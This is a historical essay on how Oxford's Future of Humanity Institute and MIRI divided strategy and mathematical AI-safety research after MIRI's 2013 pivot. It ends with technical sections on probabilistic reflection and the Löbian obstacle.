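# The division of labor between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI after MIRI's 2013 turn to mathematics

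## Two institutes working on AI risk before 2013

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. Both studied existential risk, Bostrom's term for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Both considered machine superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, to be among the worst of these dangers. In April 2013 MIRI decided to concentrate on the mathematics of safe AI. By June 2014 it said it was leaving most strategy research to other groups, chiefly FHI. Strategy research meant studying how advanced AI will probably arrive and what people can do about it now.

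That is a division of labor on paper, but whether it changed what either group did depends on what they were already doing. FHI was not founded as an AI institute, and MIRI spent much of its first twelve years on work other than research.

### Oxford: enhancement first, then AI

FHI began with a gift to Oxford from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist. The gift also created the James Martin 21st Century School, the institute's first home. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) puts the school's grants to FHI at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Sandberg, who worked at FHI from January 2006, wrote this history as the institute closed and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. By his account, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years.

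The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project, ENHANCE, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement and had little to do with AI. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008, and the Oxford team handled the part on cognitive enhancement, the use of technology to improve memory, attention and reasoning. Sandberg describes the project as partly a shelter that let the staff spend some time on the questions they cared about while delivering what the funder wanted. Those questions settled into three groups: enhancement and other technologies that could transform the human condition, global catastrophic risks, and how to think well about such uncertain matters.

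Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have done more to satisfy grants than to advance the institute's mission. In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published an edited collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and a conference of the same name included AI as one of several topics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, spoke at the conference and wrote chapters for the book. The same year Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software closely enough for the copy to think.

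AI became central to FHI's work around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in general in 2009, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile, FHI was winding down its work on enhancement, because its likely effect on the coming years had begun to look minor compared with catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first explicitly about AI, and circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's book there. It then hired Stuart Armstrong (2011) and Daniel Dewey (2012), whom Sandberg calls technical AI safety researchers.

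Before 2013, FHI was already doing some technical work of the kind MIRI would later specialize in. Armstrong's "Utility Indifference", from 2010, proposes a way to design an AI's goals so that it does not care whether some chosen event happens. The paper is included in a list of FHI's reports on the forum LessWrong, *Link dump: Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*.

### Berkeley: research, rationality and a conference

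Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its declared purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to tax filings quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that keeps humane values however much it rewrites itself. The worry behind it was an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and becomes more capable so quickly that people have no time to correct a mistake in its goals. By 2010 the stated purpose had softened from building such a system to developing the theory of one and fostering a research community around it.

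Building that community took most of the effort. In 2006 MIRI launched the Singularity Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and the conference ran every year until 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* gives the usual attendance as more than 800. From 2006 to 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, about a million words of essays on how to reason well. They first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI had helped to start, and LessWrong grew out of them in 2009.

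MIRI spent years teaching rationality before it returned to AI. A commenter on Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013) explained that writing about high technology had not attracted enough people who could think sanely about the future, so Yudkowsky gathered a community devoted to good thinking. Fox, who had been a MIRI research associate, agreed that this worked as recruitment but called it a distraction as a strategy against AI risk.

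In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed MIRI's staff. According to Karnofsky (2011), Michael Vassar, then president, was planning an expert panel to make sense of the research on subjects like nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get MIRI's ideas into academic journals, and a fellows program gave visitors room, board and a stipend. Theory was one project among several, and the staff summed it up in a question that later became central: how can something keep modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal? Karnofsky told them he saw few achievements he would call impressive. They replied that they had often changed direction, and that they meant to prove themselves partly by publishing in traditional journals.

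The staff roughly estimated MIRI's costs at $500,000 a year and its recent income at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000. The income estimate was probably too low. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which draws on the tax filings, lists revenue of $914,898 for 2010, $946,356 for 2011 and $1,633,946 for 2012. About 30 percent of the 2011 total came from program services. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outside review of the filings up to 2009, traced all such income in those years to the Summit, so the conference was probably still an important source of money as well as publicity. The review also found that MIRI depended heavily on a few large donors and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009.

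### Three kinds of research

Luke Muehlhauser, who became MIRI's executive director in November 2011, later sorted its research into three kinds. The definitions come from MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), published after the turn to mathematics, but they fit the earlier work well enough.

Expository research is clear writing about what insiders have already worked out. For example, the book chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" sets out the case for expecting an intelligence explosion.

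Strategic research asks how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Muehlhauser's example of it was "How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To", by Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI. They studied a database of 257 predictions about AI that MIRI researchers had assembled, including 95 of when AI would arrive. Many of those 95 put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. On this evidence, experts did no better than anyone else. The online copy of the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which announced the paper, now carries a warning that the findings rest on an error in the dataset.

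Friendly AI research addresses the technical problems of designing a self-improving AI that stays humane. It often starts by restating a philosophical puzzle in precise mathematical terms. "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", for instance, examines how an agent can build a successor with the same goals and have good grounds to trust it.

MIRI admitted that its categories of expository and strategic work overlapped. Yudkowsky labeled "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" an open problem in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser counted it as strategy. The categories also did not match the division between Oxford and Berkeley. FHI's work on catastrophic risk was mostly strategic, but Armstrong's report on utility indifference was Friendly AI research, and the prediction paper belonged to both institutes.

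### The 2011 comparison

People compared the two institutes at the time, mainly to decide where to donate. In September 2011 Sotala, a donor whom MIRI hired the following year, compared FHI's achievement report for 2008 to 2010 with what he could find on MIRI's blog and publications page. The table gives the main counts from his comparison, *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala 2011).

| | FHI | MIRI |
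|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, plus 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations to papers | 59 for the 22 articles; 15 more for the brain emulation roadmap | 1 |
| Talks | 95 invited lectures and conference presentations | Not counted; far fewer at a glance |
| Events | 3 academic meetings | A Singularity Summit every year, and other conferences |
| Online | None listed | The Sequences; LessWrong, with over a million visitors by the end of 2010 |
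| Revenue | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008) and $628,000 (2009) |

Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", with the reservation that FHI was less tightly focused on AI. That reservation deserves more weight than it got, because 39 of the 59 citations went to a single paper on cognitive enhancement, which had been online in draft since 2006. The other articles had 20 between them. One commenter pointed out that several people at FHI did not work on existential risk; a recent postdoctoral fellow had been writing on Locke and the philosophy of mind. The table therefore compares everything a small philosophy institute published with the papers of a charity whose main products were essays, a website and a conference, which makes it rather weak evidence of which was doing more on AI.

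Sotala acknowledged other weaknesses. The citation counts came from Google Scholar and included self-citations, and papers from 2010 had had little time to collect any. He credited LessWrong to MIRI alone, although both institutes claimed it. A reader had estimated FHI's revenue by doubling its reported donations of about £231,000, which FHI said made up roughly half its budget, and converting the total to dollars. That estimate looks about right, since the Martin School's £1.3 million over 2006 to 2012 averages about £200,000 a year. The staffs were also similar in size. MIRI paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009, and FHI's research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of its two-year reporting period.

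Muehlhauser, who already worked for MIRI but did not yet run it, replied that the two institutes were "quite nicely complementary". He said Oxford gave FHI credibility and funding, which led to peer-reviewed papers, university press books and press coverage. MIRI had no university to answer to, so it could do odd things that worked. He cited the Sequences, LessWrong, the Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very popular fan fiction. He added that FHI covered a wider range of topics, while MIRI kept to AI risk and the reasoning skills needed to think about it.

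On this account, FHI had more prestige but less freedom than MIRI. Muehlhauser listed foundational work on Friendly AI among MIRI's strengths, but only as another thing that independence had made possible, and he did not suggest that FHI should do the strategy and MIRI the mathematics. Sandberg's later account supports this description of FHI. Its researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic, and outside faculty members sat on the panels that chose new staff. Maintaining its prestige also meant that FHI did some work on topics that mattered less to it.

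Another commenter, writing before MIRI had spun off its rationality training, came much closer to the later arrangement. The commenter suggested that when MIRI did so, perhaps it should also hand its existential risk work to FHI. The training organization could then send promising researchers to a joint MIRI and FHI effort on existential risk, and mathematicians to MIRI to work on Friendly AI theory. The commenter called the idea "fanciful", and it was not a plan of either institute.

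### MIRI sheds its other work

That first step came in 2012, when the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over the teaching of rationality from MIRI. MIRI announced the organization's new name on 8 May, replacing "Rationality Group", and in July CFAR amended its articles of incorporation to match, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR ran five workshops that year. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Applied Rationality* lists its founders as Julia Galef, Valentine Smith, Andrew Critch and Salamon, who was on MIRI's staff.

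On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Silicon Valley teaching organization that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain, which is why MIRI needed a new name. Fox thought the sale was overdue, since the Summit's speakers had always talked about whatever interested them and only occasionally about an intelligence explosion. Neither side published a price. MIRI's tax filings, as extracted by ProPublica, list $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013 but don't specify what MIRI sold. The Summit and the brand are the most likely sources of at least a good part of that money.

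Muehlhauser told supporters that MIRI had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building" and that the movement was now big enough for MIRI to "Pivot to Research". MIRI had already done some research. Its *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal, reported 11 new research publications that year and more than 30 papers in all. It also described a week in November when four people worked together on a single open problem in Friendly AI. They judged the result to be worth one to three papers.

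The appeal also shows what research MIRI planned. Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, which could not be spent on daily expenses, and in the coming months MIRI would "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" to launch a team. Muehlhauser was already using Singularity University's announcement to advertise for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. So the move toward mathematics was public and funded four months before the decision of April 2013. MIRI attributed the move to the size of its community and the sale of its conference. It named CFAR and Singularity University as the new owners of its old programs and described no role for FHI in the change.

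## The 2013 decision and the written record of the arrangement

Staff from both institutes met in December 2012, the month MIRI sold its conference. The evidence is a photograph in Sandberg's history of FHI, which he captioned to say that the two groups "think about future plans" over breakfast after a conference. The meeting was almost certainly in Oxford, where FHI was hosting its second Winter Intelligence Conference alongside AGI-12, an academic meeting on AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The Singularity Institute told its supporters that Carl Shulman, one of its researchers, had spoken there and that it had given a $1,000 prize for a paper on safe AI designs, but it did not mention any planning with FHI.

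In his caption, Sandberg calls the Berkeley group MIRI, a name it took the following month, so he must have written the caption later. He doesn't say who was at the table, what the plans were or whether anyone agreed to anything. The people in the picture could have been discussing papers, jobs or the next conference.

MIRI did its own planning from January to March 2013. It reported spending dozens of hours on this and getting advice from more than 20 outsiders, but did not say whether any of them worked at FHI. One of the outsiders was probably Wei Dai, known on LessWrong for work on decision theory. Muehlhauser later reminded Dai that he had asked for Dai's comments on a strategy document during the planning.

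Before the planning began, MIRI had settled part of the outcome by reserving most of the conference money for Friendly AI researchers. Muehlhauser repeated that commitment in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). MIRI could still decide how to use ordinary donations and the existing staff's time. Under the previous plan, from August 2011, the priorities had been, in order, public-facing research; outreach, education and fundraising; a better-run organization; and the annual Summit.

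In October 2013, Muehlhauser said that he had switched from favoring strategy research to favoring technical research at the beginning of that year, according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). If he remembered correctly, he was advertising for mathematicians before he had decided that mathematics should come first. Yudkowsky spent most of the planning period on strategy research, writing about the economics of an intelligence explosion.

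### The plan of April 2013

On 13 April, MIRI (2013) announced in a post called *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research toward Friendly AI mathematics.

MIRI mentioned FHI mainly when discussing the first change. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and said that FHI had recently stepped up its own outreach on AI and that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was starting to do the same. Both had the prestige of an elite university, which MIRI could not match. MIRI cited the press coverage CSER had received in November 2012 as an example. In the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser later described the whole decision as a move from "research plus public outreach" to a more exclusive focus on technical work.

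MIRI also relied on Oxford for exposition, though less openly. It decided not to invest much in exposition in 2013 because it thought that its existing papers, Bostrom's forthcoming book, and a survey by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposals for handling AI risk would explain most of what needed explaining.

MIRI was more guarded about strategy research. It considered further work highly valuable if the quality was high, and it expected Shulman to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. It said it was "pleased to see" FHI's work on the subject, again giving Bostrom's book as the example. Strategy would nonetheless get a minority of the research budget, because good strategy research was hard to buy, MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI, and mathematics got academic attention more easily. MIRI did not argue that FHI would do the work instead. In that part of the post, it mentioned Bostrom's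 book only as something that would help newcomers catch up.

MIRI's examples also make it hard to read the post as assigning strategy to Oxford and mathematics to Berkeley. MIRI said it had often done strategy research with FHI, and listed joint papers. Its examples of Friendly AI mathematics included two papers by Dewey, who by then worked at FHI.

MIRI also had to choose between mathematics and philosophy. It called a question in Friendly AI a philosophy problem if nobody could yet state it clearly. Its example was how to extrapolate human values, or work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A mathematics problem was one that a mathematician could start on at once, such as the Löbian obstacle. Because of Löb's theorem, an agent that acts only on what it can prove cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same proof system. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy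 problems into mathematics over time, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information. For 2013 it put philosophy aside, for much the same reasons as strategy. FHI was a philosophy institute, but MIRI did not suggest leaving these problems to FHI either.

MIRI planned to hold workshops for four to eight people at about $5,000 per workshop, host visiting fellows, have Yudkowsky write up open problems, and perhaps hire someone. It preferred workshops to new staff until it knew how to produce this kind of mathematics efficiently. MIRI said most of its choices were for 2013 only. The plan was small and covered one year, so it didn't require a promise from Oxford.

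### From welcoming FHI's work to relying on it

Later in 2013, Muehlhauser said for the first time that FHI had taken over strategy. In a comment on LessWrong, he listed his reasons for the turn to technical research, then added that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy and movement-building, and that FHI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) were now doing those things "pretty well". CEA, which shared offices with FHI, promoted the use of evidence to find the best ways of doing good. Muehlhauser made nearly the same remark, again after his other reasons, in the October conversation that Open Philanthropy published. Both times he described what other groups were doing rather than anything they had agreed to do.

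By February 2014, when Muehlhauser reviewed the previous year's strategy work, MIRI had concluded that it should stop running large strategy projects itself and instead write up what was already known and describe open questions for other people to study. This partly reversed the April plan, in which MIRI had expected little from more exposition. Muehlhauser now judged exposition to be a better use of effort than new strategy research, because MIRI and "our collaborators at FHI" had many finished ideas that nobody had explained clearly.

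The other people he had in mind were mostly graduate students looking for thesis topics. His best example was Nick Beckstead, who had written a philosophy dissertation on shaping the far future, partly because of conversations with FHI. MIRI was fitting its strategy work around the book Bostrom was writing in Oxford. It would probably wait for the book before publishing its list of topics, and it planned to promote the book and write a reading guide. But it still had not said that FHI would take on the projects MIRI was giving up.

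It said so on 11 June 2014, in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). The table compares the two plans.

| | April 2013 | June 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Public outreach | Much less effort; FHI and CSER have more prestige | Still less; most of it left to FHI, CSER and others |
| Exposition | Little investment in 2013 | No separate plan, but tutorials and an overview of the technical work |
| Strategy research | A minority of the research budget; FHI's work welcome | Finish a few projects, then do less; most of it left to FHI |
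| Friendly AI research | Mathematics first; workshops before new staff | More research, more researchers and a fundraising goal of $1.7 million |

The change is largest in the third row. In 2014 MIRI said it would reduce its strategy research, "again leaving most of that work to FHI". The word "again" probably refers to the previous item in the same list, where MIRI left most outreach to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute (FLI, a new group at MIT), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, rather than to an earlier decision about strategy research. MIRI also presented the whole list as a continuation of the April 2013 plan. That was accurate for outreach and mathematics, but it overstated the continuity in strategy research.

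CSER and FLI were to share the strategy work only "if they hire researchers". Seven weeks earlier, CSER was still looking for money to start its research programs (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). In practice, MIRI was leaving the work to FHI and any interested individuals.

### What MIRI counted as success

MIRI offered three observations as evidence that the change had worked. First, it considered the agenda "highly tractable" because it had made progress on Friendly AI on many fronts and felt nowhere near running out of things to do. Second, FHI, CSER and FLI had succeeded at outreach, partly because of their universities and impressive advisers. Third, MIRI had heard that AI researchers, persuaded by this outreach and by Russell, were beginning to ask what technical work they and their students could do. MIRI concluded that it had "tested and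 validated" its new focus and that it was time to expand.

These are reasonable grounds for continuing, but they are a weak test. Muehlhauser had admitted in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) that MIRI had no good quantitative measures of what it cared about. He blamed this partly on the executive time spent on payroll, databases and other operational improvements, and partly on his own failure to set deadlines for developing such measures. The judgment that research was going well therefore came from the people doing it. MIRI estimated that it had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. That shows that a small group could produce results, but not how much those results would help to make an AI safe.

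The third observation is secondhand but probably the best of the three, because it concerns people outside MIRI. Someone had to write a technical agenda if AI researchers were asking for one.

None of the three observations bears on strategy. MIRI didn't discuss whether FHI was answering the questions that Shulman and Yudkowsky would otherwise have worked on, or whether anyone was using the answers. It also didn't mention Bostrom's book, which was due out that summer. The experiments it had planned in April 2013 were about how to produce mathematics cheaply, so they couldn't have shown whether mathematics was a better use of its money than strategy.

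### Testing the reasons

Muehlhauser added to the April plan's reasons in a LessWrong comment and in his October remarks. He also said that his reasons differed somewhat from Yudkowsky's and drew on more considerations. Five of the reasons are worth examining, partly because they differ in how much they depend on FHI.

MIRI's first argument for limiting strategy research was that money could not easily buy it. Few people had the necessary knowledge and analytic ability, and others struggled to catch up because most of the analysis was unwritten. Muehlhauser later guessed that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to find evidence that doubled the odds of one answer to an important question.

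FHI's experience suggests that money was scarce too. Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's senior academic manager, told Beckstead that FHI had advertised a position around the end of 2012 and found four highly qualified applicants it wanted to fund, but could afford only one. The applicants weren't necessarily experts on AI, and Oxford's name may have attracted people who would not have applied to MIRI. Even so, strategy was certainly the more expensive thing to try. A researcher at FHI cost about £77,000 a year including overheads, which would have paid for about 25 of MIRI's workshops at the exchange rate in Beckstead's notes, not counting staff time.

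Another weakness of the argument is that if newcomers couldn't catch up because the analysis was unwritten, MIRI could have paid someone to write it. MIRI had just decided to cut that exposition, reasoning that Bostrom's book and the survey were coming. Strategy research was hard to buy for reasons unrelated to FHI, but MIRI's willingness to leave that problem unsolved depended on Bostrom's book from Oxford.

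The argument from comparative advantage depends most on FHI. In economics, comparative advantage means that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose MIRI could produce four theorems or four strategy papers in a year, and FHI could produce one theorem or three papers. MIRI is better at both, but it gives up only one paper for each theorem, while FHI would give up three. MIRI should therefore prove theorems and FHI should write papers.

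MIRI's evidence was that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI and that its workshops had become a hub for the subject. This shows that MIRI was good at the work, but not that it had a comparative advantage in it. By MIRI's own account strategists were very rare, and Yudkowsky was one of them, so each month he spent on mathematics was a month lost to strategy work that few others could do. The argument only works if someone else could do that strategy work while giving up less. Muehlhauser came close to saying this on LessWrong, where he mentioned FHI's strategy work and Yudkowsky's technical ability in the same sentence. The April plan made no such comparison.

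MIRI also expected mathematics to gain more traction among academics than strategy research. Strategy research crosses disciplines, requires speculation, and rests on assumptions that many academics reject, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. MIRI argued that a mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and enjoy working on it without sharing any of these assumptions. As evidence, it cited Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance online. The mathematical physicist John Baez also joined the discussion.

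A comment from a famous mathematician shows interest, but traction would mean that outsiders were doing the work. By June 2014 MIRI had found that newcomers struggled to contribute at its workshops and needed tutorials and more time, and that the people who contributed most had read and been influenced by Yudkowsky's Sequences. This is some evidence against the claim that a mathematician needs only the problem.

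Speculative arguments could, however, win over academics when they came from Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that FHI's efforts to raise awareness of AI risk had led to Russell's active involvement. This argument for mathematics would hold even if FHI did not exist, but FHI's success suggests that MIRI struggled to get attention for its strategy work as much because of its standing as because of the subject.

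Muehlhauser hoped that the focus on mathematics would attract mathematical talent, though the April plan didn't include this reason. He thought technical problems drew in the brightest young people, some of whom would then turn to strategy. Focusing on mathematics might therefore be better for strategy in the long run. His example was Paul Christiano, a silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had come to the field through an interest in cryptographic "boxes" for containing an AI, and Muehlhauser now considered him one of its most useful strategists.

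But Christiano had first spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman. On this evidence, turning a mathematician into a strategist took a lot of an existing strategist's time. In October Muehlhauser was also starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book with some of the workshop participants. His method could have worked without FHI as long as Shulman was available, but FHI was supplying the reading material.

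His last main argument was that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build a Friendly AI. His examples were how much harder it is than building any general AI, how much of the research is safe to publish, and how likely a project that narrowly fails is to produce something worse than an AI that is merely indifferent to people. He compared this to starting a company, where after some initial analysis the founder learns more by making the product. Asked in 2013 what MIRI had learned this way, he answered "Very little so far", since it had only just started. The June 2014 plan contains a few lessons about who can contribute at workshops, but none about these strategic questions.

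This argument does not depend on FHI, and it counts somewhat against the later arrangement. If people learn strategy by doing technical work, then the people best placed to learn it were in Berkeley, where MIRI was proposing to do less strategy work.

Muehlhauser also told the October meeting that MIRI had to start on the technical problems because no one else would. Yudkowsky said more bluntly that civilization was not dealing with the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". He spoke of passing community growth to CFAR but did not mention FHI in that opening statement. Neither remark was quite accurate, since FHI had hired Armstrong and Dewey to do technical work on AI safety. In June 2014 MIRI called itself the only place offering full-time jobs in Friendly AI research, although Ó hÉigeartaigh had said in April that Dewey could spend almost all his time on the work he thought most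 important. MIRI's claim was probably right if "Friendly AI research" meant its own agenda.

MIRI's reasons suggest that it would have turned to mathematics even without FHI. It had set money aside for mathematicians before it compared itself with anyone, and most of its arguments were about what mathematics could do for MIRI. FHI had more influence on what MIRI felt it could stop doing.

### FHI's side of the arrangement

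FHI does not seem ever to have said publicly that it accepted the role. The best place to look for such a statement is Beckstead's interview with Ó hÉigeartaigh, seven weeks before MIRI's second plan. Beckstead, who worked at FHI and warned readers about his bias, asked what FHI had achieved, what it spent and what it would do with more money.

Ó hÉigeartaigh never mentioned MIRI in the interview. With about £600,000 more, FHI would hire operations staff, secure Bostrom's salary, extend some contracts and recruit people in synthetic biology and the study of science and technology. With about £3 million, it might set up a joint program with CSER or FLI and study particular risks in depth, such as nuclear war and surveillance. The interview was meant to inform donors, so it is not surprising that he left out a rival charity. But if FHI had agreed to take over most of MIRI's strategy work on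 AI, one would expect to find that work in its plans for new funding.

FHI was also poorly placed to make such a promise. It had about £700,000 a year and nine researchers, and over 80 percent of its income came through two large projects due to end in 2015 and 2016. One was a collaboration with the insurer Amlin on systemic risk, the danger that insurers who rely on the same models will all fail together. Only Bostrom and Dewey were almost entirely free to choose what they worked on. The other researchers faced substantial constraints from their funders, so FHI could not freely assign them to any strategy work MIRI left to it.

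There was some coordination over money. In the LessWrong discussion *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*, a commenter from FHI defended the insurance project partly on the grounds that it brought in funds that other groups working on existential risk could not get. The commenter argued that FHI and CSER should pursue such funds where possible, to avoid diverting donations from other worthy organizations. This shows consideration for groups like MIRI, but it is not about which group should study what.

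Sandberg mentions no agreement with MIRI in his history's chapters on FHI's past and its AI research, though he describes CSER as a sibling institute. He writes that FHI recognized it might be best to leave many worthy topics to others, and wanted to work where it could add most. This is close to MIRI's reasoning about comparative advantage, but FHI applied it to its whole range of subjects, and Sandberg does not say that it led FHI to take strategy and leave the mathematics to MIRI.

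Bostrom's slides on FLI's website put FHI's own technical ideas next to MIRI's research agenda, so he did not present FHI as only the strategy partner either. The FHI ideas included tripwires for containing an AI and "oracle" systems that only answer questions. He placed utility indifference under MIRI's agenda, although Armstrong had proposed it at FHI in 2010. Shulman's position did not fit a neat division either. In April 2013, MIRI counted him as the staff member who would spend the year on strategy. By September, GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) listed him as a research associate of FHI.

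Joshua Fox saw FHI as MIRI's competitor rather than its partner, and he welcomed this. In *The Singularity Wars* he wrote that FHI was rivaling MIRI's work and in some ways surpassing it.

The record therefore contains no mutual commitment. The strongest evidence of an arrangement is the June 2014 plan, in which one side stated explicitly and publicly what it would stop doing. Muehlhauser's 2013 remarks are weaker evidence because he was only describing how the work had come to be distributed. The photograph is weaker still because the description of the meeting came later, and nobody wrote down what the meeting was about.

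An informal understanding is still quite likely. MIRI's staff gave Bostrom more than 100 hours of comments on drafts of *Superintelligence* in 2013 alone, so they knew in detail what he was working on. They could leave much of the strategy work to FHI without asking, because Bostrom was already doing it.

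## The mathematics MIRI took up

The mathematics that MIRI chose over strategy grew out of a workshop at its Berkeley headquarters from 11 to 17 November 2012. Four people attended: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz, who both worked at Google. Herreshoff had occasionally helped MIRI with the mathematics of Friendly AI since 2007. They met mainly to find out how large a research team should be and whether their problem was tractable. The Singularity Institute told its supporters that it had thought a significant result unlikely in a single week.

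The problem was how an AI that rewrites itself can trust its own reasoning. Christiano arrived with the idea of using probabilities. According to Yudkowsky, the group spent the week proving that one version of the idea after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that might work. They wrote it up as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" and released a draft in March 2013. MIRI later explained that this success gave it the idea of running more workshops.

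### Truth and probability

The result gets around a limit that the logician Alfred Tarski described in 1936. According to his undefinability theorem, no consistent formal language rich enough to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences.

The proof uses a version of the liar paradox. Suppose the language had a predicate "true" that applied to all of the language's true sentences and no others. The language would then contain a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true". If G were true, it would not be true, and if it were not true, it would be true. So the language cannot contain such a predicate. This is a difficulty for a self-improving AI, which would have to consider whether its own conclusions, or those of its next version, are true.

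Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a separate, richer language, or by leaving sentences like G neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects to the second approach because the language then has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many ordinary statements that a system might make about itself become undefined along with the paradoxes.

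Christiano and the others proposed that a system should instead assign every sentence φ a probability, P(φ), and be able to talk about those probabilities. They required its probabilities to obey a reflection principle, for any rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the probability a system assigns to a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact. A system that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But the principle never makes the system certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

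That small uncertainty is enough to avoid the paradox. Let G be the sentence "The system gives G a probability below 0.3".

1. If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of that. But that is what G states, so the system would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1.
2. If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that G was false, and P(G) would be 0.
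3. The only value left is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) is very close to 0.3, but not which side of 0.3 it is on. It gives a probability of 0.3 to its being below, as P(G) = 0.3 requires.

If the system were certain that P(G) was exactly 0.3, it would also be certain that G was false, and the contradiction would return.

MIRI called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and reported that the workshop had also produced an early probabilistic version of set theory. The main result had two weaknesses from the start. The proof relied on a fixed-point theorem, so it showed that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but not how to compute one. Also, no one had shown how a self-modifying AI would use the result.

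A later proof on the Alignment Forum, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, showed a more serious limit. A system that obeys the reflection principle can estimate each of its own probabilities almost exactly, but it must assign zero probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and that it obeys the principle.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

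The problem with self-trust is easier to see in an agent that acts only on proofs. This problem comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T has a proof of φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove □φ → φ, the claim that φ is true if T has a proof of it, for every sentence φ.

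1. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "□L → φ".
2. A proof of L would therefore give T a proof of □L → φ. It would also give T a proof of □L, because T can verify its own proofs. Together these would give a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 2, T proves □L → φ.
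4. But "□L → φ" is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

Let φ be a false sentence such as 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

MIRI called the consequence for AI the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an agent deciding whether to build a faster successor. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and the successor would follow the same rule and also use T.

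1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The agent cannot go through the successor's actions one by one. If it could predict them all, the successor would hardly be an improvement. It can only inspect the successor's design and prove a general fact: if the successor takes an action b, it has a proof in T that b is safe.
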